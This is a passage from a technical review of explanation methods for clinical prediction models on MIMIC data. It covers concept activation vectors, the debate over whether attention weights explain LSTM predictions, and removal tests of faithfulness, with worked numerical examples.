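If the method picks 276.4, it deletes all four entries that begin with 276, which empties visit 1 and shortens visits 2 and 4. Deleting related codes together avoids the trouble occlusion has with features that carry the same information. It also shortens the search, because the record's seven different codes allow 128 combinations of deletions, while its three groups allow only eight.

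Next, the network predicts diagnoses for every artificial patient, and a small decision tree learns to copy its predictions. The tree takes one number per code instead of a sequence, so each code gets 0.5 for appearing at the last visit, 0.25 for the visit before, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on, and these are added up. In the example, code 276.2 appears at visits 1 and 4 and scores 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625. The explanation is the path the patient takes through the tree. One rule in the paper requires code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure, to appear at least once in the last three visits.

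On 1,000 patients from MIMIC-III, trees built this way agreed with the network at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement fell to 0.73 when the method varied each code separately and at random. Panigutti and colleagues scored each version on artificial patients generated the same way, so part of the gap may arise because the network's predictions are easier to copy on records with deleted groups.

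The ontology limits what the groups can be. It contains only diagnoses, so it leaves out the surgical patient's temperature, heart rate and ketorolac. It also sorts many diseases by organ, which puts pneumonia and an infected wound in different branches, although a doctor might group them together as infections.

The larger problem, as Mincu and colleagues noted, is timing, because hospitals assign these codes at the end of a stay, mainly for billing. This doesn't affect Doctor AI, which predicts the next visit from completed visits, but a model that updates its prediction every hour would be using information from the future. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission, for 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV. A logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976.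 Its strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which doctors would typically record when a patient was already dying or dead. MIMIC has no timestamps for these codes, so researchers can't keep only the early ones. Even so, 37 of the 92 published same-admission models that Ramadan and colleagues reviewed used these codes as inputs. The tutorial *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* adds that a code may stand for a diagnosis that doctors considered but never confirmed.

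### A concept as a direction in the activations

At hour 26 the network has only the current input and its own activations, so any trace of an infection has to be in one of these. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) had already developed a way to look for concepts in the activations of image classifiers. In their standard example, they test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras.

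A layer with 200 activations places every input at a point in a space with 200 dimensions. Kim and colleagues collect pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures, run both through the trained network and record the activations *a* of one layer. They then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of points with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing toward the concept examples and scaled to length 1:

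$$w^\top a + b > 0 \;\text{ for concept examples} \qquad v_C = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Testing a concept requires no change to the network. The concept doesn't have to be an input or a label, since examples can define it. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered more than other concepts when a network recognised dumbbells.

To test whether the concept matters for a class, Kim and colleagues calculate how the class score changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which the class score rises. Because even a random set of images produces a direction, they repeat the procedure with many random sets, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

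Kim and colleagues checked TCAV in a case where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, some of which were wrong, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which score single pixels, for two of the networks. People could tell from the maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence for explaining networks with concepts rather than single inputs, but only for images, where a pixel means far less to a person than a creatinine value means to a doctor.

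The medical test in the same paper used a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The model often graded mild disease as moderate. TCAV showed that the model's "mild" predictions were sensitive to a type of lesion that doctors associate with moderate disease. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would want the model to give that lesion less weight.

### Choosing patients and controls

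A concept develops over time in a patient's record, so Mincu and colleagues had to choose which hours to use as well as which examples. They defined their concepts by applying rules to patient records, with advice from clinicians. For kidney damage from drugs, the concept group consists of patients who had normal kidney function, received an NSAID such as ketorolac, and later developed acute kidney injury of any stage. The controls also went from normal kidney function to kidney injury, but had not received an NSAID beforehand.

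Patients in both groups develop kidney injury, so the direction that separates the groups should reflect what is particular to the NSAID patients and not kidney injury in general. Kim and colleagues call a CAV between two chosen groups *relative*. The rule does not establish that the drug caused the injury, because a patient whose kidneys failed from sepsis the day after a dose of ibuprofen would also be in the concept group.

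The classifier would also pick up any other differences between the two groups. Mincu and colleagues therefore matched each concept patient with a control on age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to kidney injury, and whether the patient died in hospital. They put these variables on a common scale, added up the absolute differences for each possible pair, and used a standard matching algorithm to find the set of pairs with the smallest total.

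### Three ways to use the time window

The next step is to choose a window of hours in which the concept should be present. The surgical patient meets the criteria for kidney injury at hour 48, so a 24-hour window would run from hour 24 to hour 48. Mincu and colleagues tried three ways of turning a window into examples for the classifier.

The end-point approach gives the classifier only the activations at hour 48, so each patient provides one example. It assumes that the final state sums up everything that led to it, which is plausible for an RNN because its activations carry information forward. Mincu and colleagues did not use this approach for the NSAID concept because both groups have the same end point.

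**All steps.** Every hour in the window becomes a separate example. To keep patients comparable, Mincu and colleagues took about ten evenly spaced hours from each. This provides more data, but it assumes that the concept is visible in the activations throughout the window. If a patient's infection first affects the activations at hour 26, hours 24 and 25 are mislabeled.

The difference method gives the classifier the activations at the end minus those at the start, so the concept activation vector (CAV) represents a change. Suppose two units have activations (3, 0) at hour 24 and (3, 2) at hour 48, and the 3 reflects long-standing diabetes. The difference is (0, 2), which removes the diabetes. The drawback is that an infection already under way at hour 24 would largely cancel out too.

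In their experiments, the version with all steps worked best on hours outside the window.

### Testing whether the network encodes the concept

The next step is to test whether the classifier can tell concept examples from controls. Mincu and colleagues draw 100 random samples of the examples (a bootstrap), fit the classifier on each, and measure its AUROC and balanced accuracy on the examples left out. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the concept and control groups. For comparison, they shuffle the concept and control labels ten times per sample and refit the classifier each time, which gives 1,000 results from data with no real pattern. They count the concept as encoded if the real classifier beats the shuffled ones on both measures at p < 0.05, which roughly means that fewer than one in twenty shuffled classifiers do as well.

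This test is easy to pass, and one of their concepts passed with an accuracy between 61% and 65%. The accuracy is more informative than the p-value, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats it as a measure of how far a network has encoded a concept. But accuracy can mislead if several hours of data come from one patient, because those hours resemble each other and the classifier may recognise the patient instead of the concept. Mincu and colleagues also tested their classifiers on other patients, at all hours of their stays, which guards against this.

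A concept that fails the test may still affect the model's predictions. Mincu and colleagues note that the patients may have been too varied, or the time window may have missed the relevant hours. Passing the test also does not show that the model uses the concept. Drug orders are inputs to the network, so a dose of ketorolac could be detectable in the activations without affecting the predicted risk. The method therefore needs separate scores for a concept's presence and its influence.

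### The concept presence score and concept sensitivity

The concept presence score, which Mincu and colleagues write as tCA, measures how closely a patient's activations point in the direction of the CAV. They mostly apply it to the change in activations over a fixed lag *dt*, such as 24 hours:

$$\text{tCA}_C(t) = \frac{(a_t - a_{t-dt})^\top v_C}{\lVert a_t - a_{t-dt} \rVert}$$

The score is a cosine, so it runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means the activations have moved almost exactly in the direction of the concept, and a negative score means they have moved away from it.

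Concept sensitivity (CS) measures how much the predicted risk changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV. If *h* stands for the rest of the network, from this layer to the risk, then

$$\text{CS}_C(t) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a_t + \epsilon v_C) - h(a_t)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a_t)^\top v_C$$

Mincu and colleagues call this a cosine similarity, but the formula does not divide by the length of the gradient. The result is a directional derivative, the slope in one chosen direction, and has no fixed range.

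Suppose a layer has two activations. Over the past 24 hours they changed by (1, 2), and the gradient of the risk is (0.3, −0.1). Concept A is infection and concept B is dehydration. The length of the change is √5, or about 2.236.

| | A: infection | B: dehydration |
|---|---|---|
| Direction (CAV) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Movement along the CAV | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 | 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 |
| Presence score | 2.2 / 2.236 = 0.98 | −0.4 / 2.236 = −0.18 |
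| Sensitivity | 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 | 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30 |

Dividing the sensitivities by the gradient's length, 0.316, would turn them into cosines of 0.32 and 0.95. For a patient whose gradient is ten times smaller, (0.03, −0.01), the cosines would be the same, but the sensitivities would be 0.01 and 0.03, which correctly shows that neither concept has much effect on that patient's prediction. Someone who read CS as a cosine would therefore mistake 0.10 for a weak alignment on a scale that ends at 1. CS is a rate of change and can only be compared with other rates.

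### When presence and sensitivity disagree

In the example, the patient's activations have moved strongly toward infection, but the prediction is three times as sensitive to dehydration, which is absent. The presence score depends on the patient's activations and the CAV, so it would be the same even if the final layer ignored infection. Sensitivity depends on the gradient and the CAV, and it can be high in a patient who shows no sign of the concept.

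High sensitivity to an absent concept can be useful because it suggests that the predicted risk would rise if the patient became dehydrated, although it is not evidence that dehydration would harm the patient's kidneys. Neither score alone shows how much a concept has contributed so far. That contribution is the movement along the concept's CAV multiplied by its sensitivity. Infection has added about 2.2 × 0.10 = 0.22 to the risk, and the movement away from dehydration has subtracted 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. The total is 0.10, the same as the gradient multiplied by the whole change, 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2. Infection has had the larger effect despite its lower sensitivity. The contributions sum exactly to the total because these two directions are at right angles and there are only two dimensions, but real concepts overlap, so their contributions would not add up this way.

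Like any gradient, sensitivity can also be low because the prediction has levelled off. Mincu and colleagues take the gradient of the risk itself, which equals the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p), where *p* is the risk. That factor is 0.22 at a risk of 34% and 0.03 at 97%. For the same gradient in log-odds, sensitivity to an infection that pushed a patient's risk to 97% would be about an eighth of what it would be at 34%.

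The presence score has a similar weakness. If an infection has been stable for three days, the activations may hardly change over the 24-hour lag, and the score then reflects the direction of a tiny change. A change of (0.01, 0.02) has the same presence score as a change of (1, 2). Mincu and colleagues suggest that both scores are better suited to moments when something changes, such as when the predicted risk crosses the alert threshold.

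### The assumption of linearity

The method assumes that a concept gets stronger along a straight line through the activations. That can fail even when the network distinguishes the concept perfectly. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its training does not require the two striped animals to be on the same side of a flat boundary. Potassium, which is dangerous when too low or too high, could cause the same problem in a clinical model. If one activation is −2 for low potassium, 0 for normal and 2 for high, no single threshold separates abnormal from normal.

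Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one, so a concept becomes a region of the activation space instead of a direction. They then measure the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. This method copes with scattered concepts, but it no longer measures how the prediction would change if the concept became stronger, only how often the concept and the class occur together in the activations.

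Concept tests may miss information that a recurrent network stores in the size of its activations rather than their direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 activations, stored each symbol's position this way. Swapping symbols by replacing separate linear parts of the activations worked 0% of the time in these networks, while swapping them by scale worked 83% and 87% of the time. In networks with 512 or more activations, the linear method worked in at least 91% of cases. The kidney model of Mincu and colleagues falls between these sizes, with 200 activations per layer. Repeating symbols is a very different task from predicting kidney injury, so this doesn't show that clinical models store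 concepts by size. If one did, the presence score would probably miss them, because it divides by the length of the activation change.

How far a sensitivity can be extrapolated also depends on linearity. The gradient describes a very small step, but going from healthy to septic is a large one, and the gates of a GRU may respond quite differently along the way. The formula also changes the activations at only one hour, so it doesn't measure how the prediction would differ if the concept had been present for the past day. Mincu and colleagues list this as future work.

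### How controls change the meaning of a concept

A CAV represents the difference between two groups, so changing the control group changes the concept it represents. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Explaining Explainability* with a model for melanoma, a skin cancer. Their classifiers for medical concepts reached accuracies of only 50% to 65% with random images as controls, compared with 60% to 75% with images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept.

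Concepts that occur together are harder to separate. Nicolson and colleagues made artificial images in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise striped triangles. The network made no mistakes on striped triangles, yet the TCAV score for red was high even though colour was irrelevant to the task. The directions for red and triangle had become similar, so a test of one partly measured the other. The same problem arises with ketorolac, an NSAID that doctors often give after surgery. If the NSAID group contains many surgical patients and the control group contains few, the CAV will partly represent surgery. Matching on age, sex, length of stay, timing and death would not remove that difference.

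The result can also depend on the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues found cases in which a concept seemed to count towards a class in one layer and against it in the next. They recommend testing several layers and checking whether the CAVs of related concepts point in similar directions.

The CAV also varies with the random sample of controls. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the variances of the CAV and of concept sensitivity are inversely proportional to the number of random examples. The TCAV score often stays unstable even with more examples, because it counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, and values near zero keep changing sign. Averaging several runs reduces this instability. Mincu and colleagues avoid the sign problem by averaging the sensitivities themselves.

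More controls are easy to find for images, but not when patients must be matched. Mincu and colleagues had 65 patients in each group for one version of the NSAID concept. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept examples fixed in their analysis, so extra controls would not reduce the uncertainty from having only 65 patients with the concept. Their experiments covered images, text and tabular data, but not RNNs or time series.

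### Defining concepts by rule

Infection is harder to identify in a patient record than stripes are in a picture, so Mincu and colleagues used antibiotic prescriptions as a stand-in. But surgeons often give antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection, so some patients who received them may never have had one. The resulting concept activation vector (CAV) might represent staff decisions more than the patient's condition. Kaji and colleagues had the same difficulty when treatments dominated their attention rankings. A rule that also required a fever and a high white cell count would be closer to what doctors mean by infection, but it would leave fewer examples.

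Mincu and colleagues see it as a strength that the concepts must be defined by clinicians, who can choose ones they could act on, such as dehydration or drug toxicity. They also warn of confirmation bias, since a researcher who expects to find a concept can keep adjusting the groups and the window until the test succeeds. Fixing the rules for both before looking at any results would reduce that risk.

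Concept testing would not help with concepts that nobody thought to define. One response is to extract concepts from the activations without labels, as *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) does for a model that predicts death on MIMIC-III.

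## Tests of whether attention rankings are stable and faithful

The evidence for most of the attention rankings described so far is that the top features look sensible to a doctor. This shows that the rankings are plausible but not that they are faithful, and only Li and Padman's masking test went further. Other researchers have checked faithfulness by changing the weights inside a trained network, by training the same network many times and comparing the weights, and by removing the highest-ranked inputs. The best-known of these experiments used text, including hospital notes, and researchers repeated them on time series only later.

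### Changing the weights in a trained network

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on bidirectional LSTMs with ordinary attention over the activations. Two of their datasets were discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, averaging about 2,000 words. The tasks were to predict whether a summary carries the billing code for diabetes and to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia.

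They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, computed by deleting one word at a time (occlusion applied to text). They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when they agree no more than chance. On the two hospital tasks, τ between attention and gradients was between 0.38 and 0.47. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The results for leave-one-out were almost the same.

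Some of the disagreement could be noise, because most words in a long summary are unimportant and their order in either ranking is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace accept this but give two reasons to doubt that it is the main cause. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, although the irrelevant words affect them too. In a simpler network with no RNN, where each activation depends on a single word, τ between attention and gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia, which fits the explanation that RNN activations mix information from several words. They could not rule out that attention and gradients agree on the few most important words and differ only on the rest.

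The next experiment kept the network's activations fixed and replaced the attention weights. One test shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the prediction. The other searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01.

The one-activation RNN from the discussion of ordinary attention shows why such weights are easy to find. Its activations were 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and its weights were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the final layer applies σ directly to the context vector, the prediction is 0.698. Weights of 0, 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.707, which is within the limit. The top-ranked step changes from step 3 to step 2, but the prediction hardly changes because the activations are so similar. Neither set gives the largest weight to step 1, where the only input arrived.

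For many texts in all their datasets, Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction, even where the original weights were concentrated on a few words. The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search for alternatives found only weights similar to the originals. They suggest that a few words in these summaries almost determine the diagnosis, so the network has to attend to them. For patients without the diabetes code, no such words exist, and very different weights gave the same prediction.

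*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the experiments on tasks closer to clinical prediction. These were predicting readmission within 30 days, death within a year and 25 acute conditions from MIMIC-III notes, and complications after hip and knee surgery from the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Adding attention raised an LSTM's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for death, although a logistic regression on word counts did about as well (0.70 and 0.82). Agreement between attention and gradients was again modest, with an average τ between 0.24 and 0.49, and in most cases very different attention weights left the prediction unchanged.

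In another test, the trained LSTM's attention weights were replaced with weights taken from the logistic regression. Each word's weight then depended only on how strongly the regression linked that word to the outcome, not on the patient or the surrounding text. This lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission, from 0.83 to 0.80 for death, and from 0.86 to 0.81 for the 25 conditions, the largest drop. For knee surgery, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The two sets of weights often differed considerably, so a doctor would have seen different words highlighted for nearly the same prediction.

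### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead picked new weights for each text separately, so no network had ever produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that when a model combines nearly 2,000 activations into one number, many different weights can give the same prediction, and this does not make the weights the network chose meaningless. They proposed four tests that they considered fairer.

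"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether the network needs attention at all, using LSTMs trained with the same weight on every word. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, which the paper then drops. On the hospital tasks, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, so the learned weights do improve performance on both.

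They then trained the ordinary model from eight random starts to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied widely for summaries without the diabetes code. This makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for these summaries less surprising, but it also means that a highlighted word in such a summary is weak evidence of what drove the prediction.

The third test used the LSTM's attention weights in a much simpler network that reads each word without context. If the weights mark useful words, they should help the simple network too.

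| Model | Diabetes (F1) | Anaemia (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On both tasks, the LSTM's weights were better than those the simple network learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the diagnosis.

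The "adversary" in the last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole LSTM to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Unlike the search by Jain and Wallace, this method has to use one set of parameters for all patients. On diabetes, an adversary matched the original's F1 of 0.775 with an average difference in weights of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. For anaemia the difference was 0.48, again with no loss of accuracy. When they pushed the difference on diabetes to 0.65, F1 fell to 0.690, slightly below the LSTM with equal weights.

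The simple network did badly with the adversary's diabetes weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take as evidence that the original weights are better than arbitrary alternatives. However, they took the adversary's weights from the version whose F1 had fallen to 0.690, not from the one that matched the original, which probably makes the drop look larger. On anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the many positive cases and to a few highly predictive words that even an adversary has trouble avoiding. They also note that the adversary's weights stayed closer to the original weights on anaemia than on the other datasets.

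### What the weight experiments establish

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that an LSTM can give the same predictions with quite different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that this should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model, but that it does not invalidate attention as a plausible account.

Jain and Wallace's search shows that a prediction does not determine the weights. It cannot show that the network ignored the weights it actually used, since the prediction was calculated with them. The trained adversary shows that accuracy does not determine the weights either, but the adversary is a different network, so it is weak evidence about how the original works. The simple-network test shows that the weights pick out words that predict the diagnosis, but those words could be useful to almost any model, including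 one that uses them differently from the LSTM. None of these experiments directly measures whether a highly weighted word drove the original network's prediction. The leave-one-out comparison comes closest, and its results agreed only modestly with the weights.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the premise of the debate over whether attention explains a model's output. Methods such as integrated gradients and occlusion can show a developer which inputs mattered, and they usually follow the whole calculation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one point in the middle of it. They also find it odd that researchers judge attention by how well it matches gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. A gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network, which weakens the usual defence that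 attention needs no extra computation. They allow that attention may help users with other goals, such as finishing a reading task faster.

All of this evidence comes from text. The diabetes task is closer to looking something up than to forecasting, because the summary often states the answer. A table of vital signs rarely has a single cell that gives the answer. It also has features as well as hours, and an RNN's activations may change little from one hour to the next in a stable patient. In that case, shifting attention between neighbouring hours would change the prediction even less than shifting it between words. The figures for notes therefore cannot be applied to time series, although the underlying cause, activations that mix many inputs, is the same in both.

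### Retraining the same network

Neural networks start training from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data can end up with different weights and about the same accuracy. To test attention on clinical time series, Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained 1,000 versions of an attention LSTM from different random starts to predict death and to sort patients into severity groups. For the same patient, the attention scores differed significantly between versions. They also inspected the weights and found no consistent focus on the same combinations of feature and time. They conclude that attention is unreliable for explaining clinical decisions.

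The result shows that the rankings are unstable. This could be because the weights are unfaithful and vary even when the networks use the same information. The networks could also be using different information, in which case faithful explanations should differ.

The surgical patient's temperature and white cell count both rose because of the same infection, and a network could learn to rely on either. Suppose network A gives her a 34% risk at hour 26 and depends mostly on temperature. Network B gives her the same risk, but its highest attention weight is on the white cell count. The table shows two possible results of replacing each value with a normal one.

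| Network | Highest attention weight | Risk with normal temperature | Risk with normal white cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Temperature | 20% | 33% |
| B, if it uses other information | White cells | 33% | 20% |
| B, if its weights are unfaithful | White cells | 20% | 33% |

The attention weights are the same in both rows for B, so the rows can be told apart only by changing the inputs, not by comparing weights across any number of retrained networks.

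Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, provide some evidence that networks trained from different random starts do differ. They trained text classifiers from ten random starts each, including LSTMs for the same diabetes and anaemia tasks. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words changed from one start to another, and the diabetes task was among the least stable. Gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input, shifted similarly. These methods should have been more stable if only attention were unfaithful, which suggests that at least some of the variation lies in the networks. All three methods may also be noisy, and the networks varied in accuracy. On the diabetes task, the LSTMs averaged 87.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

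Madhyastha and Jain argue that models which perform well on a task should give roughly the same reasons for a decision regardless of the random seed. That seems too strong for medical records, where many measurements carry overlapping information. The two researchers reduced the variation in accuracy by averaging the network's parameters over the course of training, which cut the standard deviation on the diabetes task to 0.6 points without lowering average accuracy.

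A better version of the 1,000-network experiment would remove each network's top-ranked inputs, then separately remove the inputs another network ranked highest, and compare the effects. If removing each network's own top inputs lowered its prediction more, the rankings would be faithful and the networks would rely on different inputs.

The instability matters to doctors in either case. A hospital that retrains its model every year could show them different reasons for the same patient at the same predicted risk, even though neither the patient nor medical knowledge had changed. The ranking would at best describe one training run. It should not serve as evidence about the causes of kidney injury or death, although several papers on attention in intensive care use it that way. Averaging over many networks would give a more stable ranking, but it would describe the average network rather than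 the one in use.

### Agreement with a transparent model

Some researchers support attention rankings by comparing them with a model with interpretable weights. In *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models*, Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues (2021) predicted death within seven days for 10,616 heart patients from MIMIC-III, using 48 variables from the first ten hours in intensive care. Like Kaji and colleagues, they applied the attention weights to the inputs before the LSTM. But their softmax runs across features within each hour instead of across days within each feature, so the weights can at least be compared between features.

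They averaged each feature's weight over the ten hours, took the median across patients, and compared the results with the coefficients of a logistic regression. The regression used the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each time-varying variable, and they kept the coefficient with the largest absolute value. Across the 48 features, the correlation was 0.611 (95% confidence interval 0.395 to 0.763). The highest-ranked features included two drugs that raise blood pressure (norepinephrine and phenylephrine), creatinine, male sex and age, all of which they link to known risks.

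The correlation shows that the LSTM's attention and a separate regression model broadly agree about which features are associated with death. This is evidence that the attention ranking is plausible, because the regression effectively summarizes the statistical patterns in the data, but it doesn't show that the ranking is faithful to the LSTM. If the LSTM had learned something new, a faithful ranking would disagree with the regression. An unfaithful ranking could still match the regression by picking out well-known risk factors that the LSTM barely uses. The experiment by Jain and colleagues supports this distinction, since weights from a logistic regression worked almost as well inside an LSTM as the LSTM's own weights, even when the two sets differed considerably.

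Squaring the correlation gives 0.37, so a linear relationship with the regression coefficients accounts for just over a third of the variation in the attention weights. Gandin and colleagues calculated the correlation for only one of their ten trained models. That model's AUROC is also weak support for the LSTM, since the ten LSTMs averaged 0.790 and the regressions 0.779. A hospital that wanted a ranking in line with the regression could use the regression with little loss in average AUROC.

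They did not expect full agreement, which they say would make no sense for a complex non-linear model. They see the weights as an aid for finding bias and checking which variables matter, but acknowledge that the weights do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk.

Agreement with physiology also doesn't establish that attention weights are faithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns about attention weights, yet credits attention with "genuine interpretability" in a model that estimates the depth of anaesthesia from brain waves. It does so because slow brain waves got more weight when the model predicted deeper anaesthesia, as neurophysiology would suggest. That makes the weights plausible, but a removal test would still have to show that the prediction depended on those waves.

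### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers usually report two numbers from a removal test. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the prediction falls when they remove the highest-ranked inputs. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when they keep only those inputs and remove everything else. With $x$ for the patient's record, $R$ for the top-ranked part of it and $f$ for the predicted risk,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R \text{ alone})$$

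A faithful ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means that the top inputs are sufficient. Fan and colleagues combine the two measures by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency.

The table compares two invented rankings for the surgical patient, whose predicted risk is 34%.

| Top four features | Risk without them | Risk with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Combined score |
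|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, heart rate, white cells, antibiotic | 18% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.154 |
| Creatinine, age, sodium, haematocrit | 28% | 20% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.052 |

The ranking with the signs of infection has better comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Because the test removes all four features together, it also measures the joint effect that occlusion misses. The combined score depends mostly on comprehensiveness. If the infection ranking had the other ranking's sufficiency of 0.14, its score would fall by only a tenth, to 0.138. With the other ranking's comprehensiveness of 0.06, it would fall by more than 60%.

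The result also depends on what replaces the removed values. Bastings and Filippova warn that a record with values removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction can change because the record is unusual rather than because those values were important. In hospital data, the absence of a laboratory result can also be informative.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, whose removal tests include raw attention and learned concepts, compares three ways to remove an event: deleting it, replacing it with the variable's median, and replacing it with the same patient's nearest other reading. Its main results use the nearest reading, as the most realistic choice. For the surgical patient, this would change the white cell count at hour 26 from 15.2 to 8.0, her value at hour 2, which is a fair test. But her heart rate at hour 26 would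 be replaced with a reading from an hour earlier or later, which is probably almost the same, so the prediction would barely move even if the network relied heavily on heart rate. Such a test may therefore make frequently measured vital signs look less important than laboratory results.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Fan and colleagues ran removal tests on models that used diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV to predict death, length of stay or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each of these three tasks they trained a transformer, StageNet (a recurrent network designed to track the stage of a patient's disease) and StageAttn (StageNet with an added attention layer). They then applied six explanation methods, and a baseline that ranked inputs at random, to about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

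One of the six methods, which they call Chefer after the first author of the 2021 paper that introduced it, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, instead of ranking by the weights directly. A weight therefore counts only if changing it would change the prediction. The usual version sets negative products to zero. The method then combines the results across the attention layers to score each input.

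The calculation is simple for ordinary attention over an RNN, where the score before the final σ is $W c + b$ and $c$ is the weighted sum of the activations. With the activations held fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $W h_t$, and the product is

$$\alpha_t \cdot W h_t$$

This is exactly what hour $t$ adds to the score. The following invented numbers show how far this can differ from the raw weights.

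| Hour | Attention weight | Gradient $W h_t$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 26 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 39 | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 |

Raw attention ranks hour 12 first, although that hour adds almost nothing to the score. Gradient-weighted attention ranks hour 26 first by a wide margin. Hour 39 lowers the score, but the usual version of gradient-weighted attention would give it zero, hiding that something at that hour reduced the risk. The products still apply to activations, so the mixing problem remains.

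Fan and colleagues counted how often each method had a better combined score than another across all nine pairs of model and task. StageNet has no attention layer, so they could apply the Chefer method to only six pairs.

| Method | How it works | Beat random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer | Attention weights times gradients | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient along a path from a baseline | 9 of 9 | – |
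| SHAP | Approximate Shapley values | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | Gradients corrected for effects of softmax | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | Differences in activations from a baseline | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | Simple model fitted to altered copies | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The Chefer method also beat each of the other four methods in at least five of six comparisons, and the paper describes it as the most faithful overall. Its advantage over integrated gradients is small, though. If the two were equally good, the Chefer method would still win four or more of six comparisons about a third of the time by chance, and the six comparisons are not independent because they share patients and models. A safer conclusion is that the two were about equally faithful and both better than the rest. DeepLIFT did worse than random ranking three times, all on models with attention, which makes it a poor basis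 for explanations at the bedside.

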